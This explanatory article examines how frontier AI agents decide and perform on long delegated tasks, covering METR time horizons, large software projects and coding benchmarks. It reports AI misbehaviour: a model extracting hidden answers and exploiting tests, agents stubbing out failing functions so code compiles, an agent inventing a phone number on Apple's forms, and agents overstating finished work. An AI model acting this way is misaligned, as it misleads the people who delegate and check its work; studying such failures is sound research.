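# How well frontier language models make decisions on large delegated tasks, compared with what people expect

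## What counts as a good decision in delegated work

Frontier language models are the most capable language models available at a given time. Many people use them to answer questions, but companies and individuals now also delegate tasks to them that last hours or days, such as a software project, a research question, a simulated shop or a person's errands. Whoever delegates the task sets the goal, supplies the resources (files, money, computing time) and judges the result, but doesn't direct each step. The model has to choose what to try, when to change course, how to spend the budget and when to stop. How well it makes those choices is separate from how much it knows or how cleanly it writes code.

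A language model by itself only produces text. To do delegated work, it runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. A model run this way is called an agent, and the software around it is the scaffold (or "harness"). The scaffold executes the model's commands, stores notes, retries failed steps and may start other agents for parts of the job. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that the scaffold, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. A success rate therefore describes the model and scaffold together.

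*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes an example task from the test suite of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit. The agent is given a backtesting tool, a Python program that replays trades on past market data, and has to speed it up by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The target is a thirtyfold speedup, and every function of the tool must still work. A human expert needs about eight hours to do this.

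### Decision, execution and outcome

An agent that takes on this tool soon has to choose whether to measure which part of the program uses the most time or start at once on the part that looks slow. It may also have to choose between moving one function to the graphics chip and reorganising how the whole program stores its data. These choices are decisions, while writing the chosen kernel without mistakes is execution. The outcome is whether the tool ends up fast enough and still correct.

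A single success score records only the outcome, so it doesn't show whether an agent failed because of a poor decision or poor execution. Suppose two agents fail at speeding up a software tool. The first picks the right function but makes an indexing error when rewriting it, so it needs better testing. The second writes flawless code for a function that accounts for 2% of the running time, where even an infinitely fast version would speed up the tool by about 2%. It needs better judgement about where to work.

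Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the agent could have known at the time. A good decision can end badly because the agent never knows everything that will affect the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reorganising the data succeeds in 70% of runs and a quick patch in 40%, and that the agent's evidence favours reorganising. Reorganising is then a good decision, even though it fails in 30% of runs.

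Someone who judges the two approaches from one run of each will prefer the better one in only 42% of such pairs. In 12% (0.3 × 0.4), the patch succeeds and the reorganisation fails, so the judge prefers the worse approach. In the other 46%, both runs succeed or both fail, and the judge can't tell which approach is better. With ten runs of each, the expected gap of 30 percentage points is about 1.4 times its standard error, which is still weak evidence. With fifty, it is more than three times the standard error.

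The runs also have to be similar. If a stronger model happened to choose the patch, its better execution could hide the worse decision. The cleanest comparison starts from one run's trajectory, the full record of the agent's observations and actions. Researchers find a decision fork in it, a point where several directions are open and one leads to a better outcome. They then restart the work from that point many times in each direction. Taste-Bench tests whether models can pick the better direction at such forks.

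Comparing an agent's repeated runs of a task can reveal which choices separated success from failure only if some runs succeeded and others failed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

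Length makes the problem worse. A failure in a five-minute task could come from only a handful of steps, but in a longer task it could come from any of several hundred. Chen and colleagues found that a single pass or fail carries less information as the task grows, in both training and evaluation. The check can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into training data.

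### METR's time horizon

Most evidence on long tasks consists of outcomes, and the best-known summary of them is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR measures how long each task takes a person, then gives the same tasks to an agent. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest took a person about one second and the longest about 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files, for example, took three seconds. They drew on more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times for most tasks and estimates for some. The agent currently attempts each task six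 times, and software scores the results.

The last step fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. It has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and in the original study it was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

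A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. The person in the comparison is someone new to the job, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues in METR's own code than the staff who maintained it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. METR (2026) estimates 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 late that year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

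The 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is a reasonable central value, but it is too imprecise for fine comparisons. It is close to the end of the suite's usable range. The suite has few very long tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Below that limit, estimates also change with the method. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, the new values generally lay within the old intervals (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

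The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a machine. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

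The chart spread despite these problems. It puts GPT-2 and current models on one scale, in a unit people can understand without technical knowledge, and the points lie close to an exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the measure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and calculated that a simple extrapolation would reach a month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how researchers and Wall Street investors came to study the chart for signs that progress was speeding up or slowing down.

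By definition, an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so the horizon is not the length of work that one can safely hand over, though it is easy to read it that way. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected early on that many readers had taken the study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, which the study does not show.

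### What the time horizon leaves out

The time horizon does not directly measure the choices an agent makes during a task. An agent that finds a good approach immediately gets the same score as one that stumbles on it after trying six bad ones, provided both finish within the limits.

It also covers only tasks whose results are easy to check automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin bases his critique partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements, and the agent does not deal with other agents, rarely has to conserve a scarce resource and seldom faces consequences for a mistake. Running a business involves all four. The benchmark does track real gains on long software tasks, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it provides almost no evidence about wider automation. His objection is stronger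 against using the chart to predict how well agents will make decisions.

METR's own results support part of the criticism. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. However, models improved over time at a similar rate on both.

Company data suggest that agents can do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents succeeded without help on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In February, a model had reached about 50% success on tasks in METR's suite that would take a person 12 hours. The two measurements use different tasks and success criteria, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the gap. In *The Most Important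 Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the gap between extrapolated time horizons and real work is also growing. That conclusion is less certain, because staff may hand over harder work as their agents improve.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on the original kind of task, but METR's staff found little or nothing useful in the evaluations that models designed for them, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

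Another weakness of automatic scoring is that models can cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same basic scaffold, and calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

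| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

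The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, entirely because of how METR counts cheating. If cheating counts as success, only the test result matters. Counting it as failure penalises a choice that the person who set the task would reject, but leaves open whether the agent could have solved the task honestly. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, one of which was to assess a set of conceptual arguments.

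### How errors compound over many steps

Long tasks looked out of reach for a long time because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the result, it succeeds at a 100-step task in 0.99^100, or 37%, of its attempts.

If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, an error remains in only one step per thousand. If any remaining error makes the task fail, the agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. In general, the success rate is (1 − p(1 − r))^n, where n is the number of steps, p is the error rate and r is the share of errors repaired. The agent's success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps without repair and about 693 with it. Repairing 90% of errors therefore increases the length of task an agent can manage as much as making 90% fewer errors.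 This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who attribute the growth in time horizons primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

An agent can only repair an error it notices. It notices a crash or a failed test immediately, but nothing crashes when it spends an hour on the wrong function. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without some outside check. Bad decisions therefore probably go uncorrected for longer than bad code.

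Suppose that 95 of the 100 steps are execution, where the agent still repairs nine errors in ten. The other five are choices of direction, which it gets right 90% of the time and never revisits. It gets all 95 execution steps right in 91% of runs but all five choices right in only 59%, so the whole task succeeds 54% of the time. A few unexamined choices can therefore cause more failures than many carefully checked steps. The numbers are again invented. Real agents do sometimes revisit a choice, and a poor one may only waste time.

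A model associated with the philosopher Toby Ord turns the same arithmetic into a testable prediction. It assumes a constant failure rate: each minute of a task, in human working time, carries the same chance of a fatal error. Success then halves with every additional stretch of length h, so that

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

and h is the 50% horizon. Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 times h. Anyone who knows a model's 50% horizon can therefore predict its 80% horizon.

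METR's original suite allows a test on two models. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

A constant failure rate predicts too long an 80% horizon for both models, by a factor of more than three for Claude Opus 4.5. Even the low end of that model's interval for the 50% horizon, 109 minutes, would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still too long. On long tasks, a constant failure rate predicts too little success. For a task that takes a human 16 hours, it gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 10% chance of success, while a curve of METR's form drawn through the model's two measured horizons gives 33%.

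The most likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, as GPT-5's consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others suggests. If Claude Opus 4.5 could not do 16% of tasks, regardless of length, and failed at a constant rate on the rest, the predicted 80% horizon would drop from 93 to 27 minutes. Two data points cannot confirm this explanation, because many others would fit them equally well. If it is roughly right, a person who delegates a half-hour task should worry less about its length than about whether the agent can do that kind of task.

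Measurement may explain some of the mismatch. Both measured 80% horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that the time a task takes a human hardly affects its difficulty, so a small change in success rates could shift them by many minutes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that "80% success" has two reasonable definitions and that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The constant-failure-rate model is still useful as a baseline, but not for estimating an agent's reliability from its 50% horizon.

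### Four kinds of expectation

Whether an agent did better or worse than expected depends on whose expectation one takes.

Forecasts made before a run are the easiest to score if they include a number and a date. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. But the interval for that estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, already contained her whole 20th-to-80th percentile range. Even a careful forecast can be hard to learn from when the measurement is this imprecise.

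When a developer makes public claims about what its systems can do, it usually chooses the tasks and holds the data, but the claims can still be specific and unflattering. OpenAI reported that its agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A reader who saw only the 46% figure would underestimate the agents at monitoring and overestimate them at writing serving code.

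Users' beliefs are what people who work with agents think they gain from them. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which examined the company's internal data, treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at close to twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate doesn't measure personal speed, so it can't be used to judge how far off the staff were. A fair test would compare beliefs and measurements of the same quantity, as METR did in a trial that compared software developers' believed speed-up with their measured one.

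The agent's own report is its account of its work, including whether it has finished and how confident it is. Agents often overstate what they have done, and a person who has not yet checked the work may have little else to go on. Calibration is the match between how confident an agent says it is and how often it is right. An agent that reports 90% confidence on each of a hundred tasks but completes only 60 is badly calibrated, even if it did those 60 well.

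## Software projects that would take a team months

Large software projects are the clearest case of agents doing better than a careful forecaster expected. In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave agents two projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years each. He estimates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful human work with little help. This was more than he had expected them to manage by then, although if both estimates hold, it was at most about a third of a project.

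He doesn't name the projects. In one, the agents' program beat or nearly beat a large closed-source product in some respects and fell short of it in others, with bugs and missing features. He expected the other program to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Code quality was low in both.

### What Greenblatt's agents chose

Greenblatt ran the agents in a scaffold he had written to automate AI safety research. The scaffold mostly splits a project into parts and hands them to separate agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had consistently skipped large parts of big tasks, and he worked around this with better prompts and a better scaffold. Before starting the large projects, he spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure progress and which infrastructure to use.

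The agents made the remaining choices themselves and fairly often chose badly. They worked on the wrong things and tended to declare the job finished before trying any serious improvement. Greenblatt had to remind them which measure mattered, nudge them to continue and ask them to clean up their code, although his instructions already told them to. Many of their mistakes would have been obvious to someone who hardly knew the project. Greenblatt thinks 15 minutes of human tips a day would help a lot, even though the agents weren't very good at using advice. He also found Opus 4.5 too reluctant to use resources and its successor, Opus 4.6, too willing.

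These poor decisions didn't make the projects fail, because the agents kept finding and fixing what was wrong. The agents did much worse on a hard AI research task where the result was also easy to check. They had to improve something that experts had already optimised well, and Greenblatt tentatively estimates that they made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas, deciding which to investigate and dividing their time between them. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments and wasted a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

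These findings rest on one person's estimates of projects that outsiders can't inspect. But Greenblatt got similar results when he repeated the runs with different prompts and settings, and he reports plenty that is unflattering to the agents. It is therefore credible that agents can do months of work on some projects, but the figure of 3 to 12 months is rough.

### His forecast for the end of 2026

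On software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Greenblatt had expected agents' 50% time horizon to be about 4 times as long as on METR's test suite. He now thinks it is about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. As of 1 March 2026, he estimated that the horizon on these projects was between a month and several years, provided the agent could spend roughly what a person would cost.

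He expects a 50% horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult projects of this kind by the end of the year. At 90% reliability, he expects a horizon closer to hours or days than months, and warns that the figure will depend heavily on which projects are sampled.

The 50% and 90% horizons are much further apart than a constant failure rate would allow. With a constant rate, the 90% horizon would be log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, times the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of five years would come with a 90% horizon of about nine months. A 90% horizon of hours or days makes sense only if projects of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, which Greenblatt says they do. An agent that can rebuild a large program would still fail at some jobs that take a person a day.

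Greenblatt's forecast will be hard to score because nobody can time people on a project that takes decades. A judge would have to rely on estimates, and Greenblatt's own estimate for his two projects spans a factor of ten. The results also led him to raise his probability that AI systems will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He describes these numbers as unstable.

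### Who decided what in three public projects

Three public projects show in more detail how people and agents divided the decisions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app. Anthropic made the models in all three projects and employs both Sumner and Carlini.

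| | Bun port | C compiler | iPhone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal set by people | Translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust | Compile the Linux kernel with no outside code | Get a simple app into Apple's App Store |
| Architecture | People kept the old one | People set a few features, agents designed the rest | Agent |
| Tests | Bun's existing test suite | Existing suites and new tests from Carlini | Agent's own checks and Apple's review |
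| Stopping point | One engineer, once all tests passed | Carlini | People set the criterion and approved the release |
| Other choices by agents | How to handle memory in each data structure, where to move tangled code, how to fix each error | Which problem to work on next, how to solve it | Privacy policy, store listing, answers on Apple's forms, how to monitor the review |
| Time | 11 days | Two weeks | 45 minutes to submission, then 10 days of waiting |
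| Cost of model use | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | About $1,000 |

### The Bun port

Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Combining this with JavaScript's automatic memory management kept producing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that rewriting it in Rust would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for fixes or new features. He decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do it, though at first he didn't expect it to work.

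Sumner made the two decisions that shaped the project, which were to have the agents translate everything at once and to keep the Rust code close to the Zig code so that his team could still maintain it. He also spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the process on 3 files before extending it to all 1,448. The existing tests, with more than a million checks, worked on both versions because the team had written them in a third language.

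In each loop, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. One reviewer noticed that code that compiled and looked plausible would release a block of memory while a library was still using it, and then release it again. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once.

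Some of the agents' choices were bad. Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a directory began running commands that hid or discarded each other's unsaved changes. Later, when Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Compiling was a poor check on their work because empty functions compile too. The agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner found these problems by reading the agents' output, and he changed the process instead of repairing individual files. He banned the dangerous commands and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

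Within two days of the first full test run, the agents had cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The work cost about $55,000 for each engineer-year that he thinks the agents replaced, not counting his own time.

The port still introduced 19 known bugs that the old version did not have. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one step in Bun's development server sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the feature worked in debugging builds but broke for some users. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit that limit. The team has fixed all 19 bugs.

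The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. After 2,000 builds of a test project in one process, it used 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB, partly because of the team's later work on leaks. Almost all of the evidence comes from Sumner, whose employer owns Bun and sells the model. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, now ships with the Rust version, so it runs on millions of devices. The port clearly works, but it is less certain how easy it will be to maintain. About 4% of the code is still in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's compiler does not enforce all of its memory rules.

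### The C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a shared codebase and no internet access. In nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Of the earlier models Carlini had tried on the same project, Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a working compiler, but that compiler couldn't handle any large real program. He had not expected the Opus 4.6 result to be possible so early in 2026.

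These agents had more freedom than those on the Bun port. Carlini specified some parts of the design without explaining how to build them, and no agent coordinated the others. Each agent chose its next task, usually the most obvious one, and often kept notes on failed approaches when it got stuck. Carlini gave a few agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

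He spent most of his own effort on the tests and how they reported results. Agents would spend hours running tests if he let them, so he added a fast option that ran only a 1% or 10% sample of the tests. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 would hit the same bug, fix it and overwrite each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. Carlini, rather than the agents, made this decision, which was probably the most important of the project's later stages.

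The compiler isn't ready to replace an established one. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of building a program, still have bugs. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage takes up over 60 KB and Linux allows only 32 KB. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. He considers the compiler's source code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

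Outside opinions differed, partly because people judged the project by different standards. Kapoor and colleagues found it very impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task. They found it less impressive as software for people to use, citing a complaint that it couldn't compile a minimal program straight after installation. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner also argued that design and stewardship become more important as AI systems take over implementation.

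### The iPhone app

The app is much smaller, but publishing it involved outside reviewers and steps the agent could not test. Kapoor and colleagues belong to CRUX, a collaboration of 17 researchers that runs open-world evaluations. In these trials, an agent attempts a long, messy real task, and researchers closely read the records of a few runs. Kapoor's team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and gave it a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. They spent about eight hours setting this up and held two trial runs before the actual one.

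The agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. This cost about $25. The agent spent nearly all of the remaining $975 checking every five minutes whether Apple had responded. The researchers had chosen that interval and later regretted it. Partway through, the agent cut the cost of these checks from $35 to $3 an hour by handing them to subagents and keeping shorter notes, a good decision that no one had told it to make.

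The agent made a much worse decision when it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, though it could have asked the team for a real one. The researchers didn't notice until they reviewed its actions, and Apple approved the app anyway. They suspect the agent may have made up the number because they had told it that it was in an evaluation. The team also had to help the agent when it couldn't find login details they had already given it, which was the only avoidable intervention. Apple's rules or faults in the set-up caused four other interventions.

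The finished app works, except for a sound switch that does nothing, and a screenshot in its store listing has formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues still considered the result close enough to full automation that they warned Apple, four weeks before publishing, that it might soon receive thousands of such submissions.

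### The explanation from cheap checks

Greenblatt thinks the large projects succeeded mainly because the work was easy and cheap to check. This helps in training, because a developer can let a model attempt many such tasks and automatically reward the attempts that pass. It also helps during the run, because the agent can write tests, see which ones fail, make repairs and repeat. If the agent makes a bad choice, the tests often reveal the damage, and it can spend more time fixing it.

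The formula for compounding errors shows how much this second effect could matter. If an agent makes errors in 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 700 steps. Repairing 99% raises that to about 6,900 steps, and repairing 99.9% raises it to about 69,000. Once repair is already good, then, small improvements in it let the agent complete much longer tasks. This is why Greenblatt thinks each doubling of the time horizon on such projects is becoming easier than the last.

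He also thinks that checks during the run matter more than checks in training. He believes agents lose a lot of ability when they can't easily check their own work, even on tasks that their developers could score in training. If the developers' checks also become harder, the further loss is much smaller. The public projects fit this view reasonably well. In the Bun port, the agents could work through thousands of failed checks. The agent with the iPhone app had no test that would fail on an invented phone number, and it never corrected the mistake.

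### The explanation from splitting the work

A reply to Greenblatt's post suggests instead that projects like these may go well because they split easily into small pieces. It proposes measuring a project by a different time horizon, the smallest T for which a team of unlimited size could finish if each person worked on the project for only T hours before leaving.

For rebuilding an existing program, T may be quite short. A newcomer can pick one failing test, check what the original program does, copy that behaviour and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Almost none of this requires knowing the whole project. The reply estimates that the horizon on this definition is more like a few days or a week, even if the whole project would take a person months or a year. It also predicts that a team of short-term workers would write poor code and make many mistakes in whatever the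 tests don't cover. Greenblatt's agents and the C compiler roughly fit this pattern.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including the estimate of a few days. He objected that his agents had a limited budget, between 1% and 100% of what people would cost, whereas an unlimited supply of workers could waste any amount of effort. He also expects agents to become unusually good at doing work in pieces, because they can absorb long written notes very quickly. Even an agent that can only do a week's work at a time could then speed up research a great deal.

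Under both explanations, agents should do well at rebuilding a program that has good tests, because the work is easy to check and easy to split. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need projects with only one of these properties. A program in which many processes run at once and depend on each other can be hard to build piece by piece, even if a test can show whether it works. Writing manuals for a thousand independent functions is easy to split, but checking whether the manuals are clear takes a lot of work. Agents should do better on the program than on the manuals if ease of checking matters more, and worse if ease of splitting does.

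Researchers could also test the two effects directly. They could give agents the same project with and without access to the tests during the run, and have people attempt it in shifts of a few hours, with each shift leaving only written notes for the next. If the shifts did about as well as a permanent team, the project's length would be weak evidence of how far ahead an agent can plan.

Some existing evidence suggests that splitting up the work matters. Carlini's agents could already check whether Linux ran, but they stopped making progress and resumed only when he found a way to divide the problem. His solution also showed them more precisely where the faults were, so it improved the check as well as the division of work. Greenblatt's AI research task was also easy to check, but his agents made only a few days' progress on it, which suggests a third requirement, a supply of good ideas.

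### Very long coding benchmarks

Benchmarks of long software tasks show the same unevenness on a larger scale. In *MirrorCode*, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. Each new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to complete one task that METR and Epoch AI think would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks.

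Agents did much worse on *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a suite whose designers looked for projects that are hard to split. They estimate that each of its 20 tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. Agents have to build a working clone of Slack, for example, or translate a large Java program into Rust. Most tasks provide some tests that agents can use as they work, but stricter hidden tests decide the score. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, 1,300 runs in total, and no combination solved more than 30%.

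The paper dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models. Floyd, in *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon*, gives these scores from the benchmark's leaderboard:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 12% |

With 100 runs per model, a score of 26% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because the runs cover only 20 tasks. Opus 4.8 was probably the best of the four, but the order of the other three could easily change with different tasks.

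Desai and colleagues found that agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, gave up on tasks they wrongly considered impossible, or ended the run too early. Every task is solvable, since each comes with a working solution written by a person. In 13.8% of runs, the agent tried to exploit the tests or the environment instead of doing the work as intended.

These results fit the view that agents struggle when a project can't easily be split into parts, but they don't establish it. Agents had only 2 to 10 hours per task. One of the 20 tasks is to write a C compiler in Rust. Carlini's agents did this in two weeks, with 16 working in parallel and a person who kept improving the tests. Part of the difference between the benchmark and the successful projects must come from time, money and supervision.

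### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

Tests also leave out much of what makes code useful. In August 2025 METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

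Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, a very small sample. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original work had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so code that passed could still save time. METR used a basic scaffold and the model is now old, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

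In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 code changes, or pull requests (PRs), by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI systems. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that people have screened for fair tests.

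Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough. When METR showed them human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' approval scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

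Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed real faults. Approval rates also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR compared only the models that were the best when they were released.

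The study may underestimate what agents can do in practice. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the code quality problems. The human solutions to these issues changed only about 17 lines on average, so the rejection rate can't be applied to projects the size of Bun, where reviewers have over a million lines to read.

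## Open research questions given to agents for six days

An open research question has no tests that an agent can run to check its progress, as it could when rebuilding an existing program. The agent has to decide which ideas to try, what evidence would settle the question and when the answer is good enough to publish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two such questions about AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but experts rejected both of their papers.

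### How a shadow evaluation works

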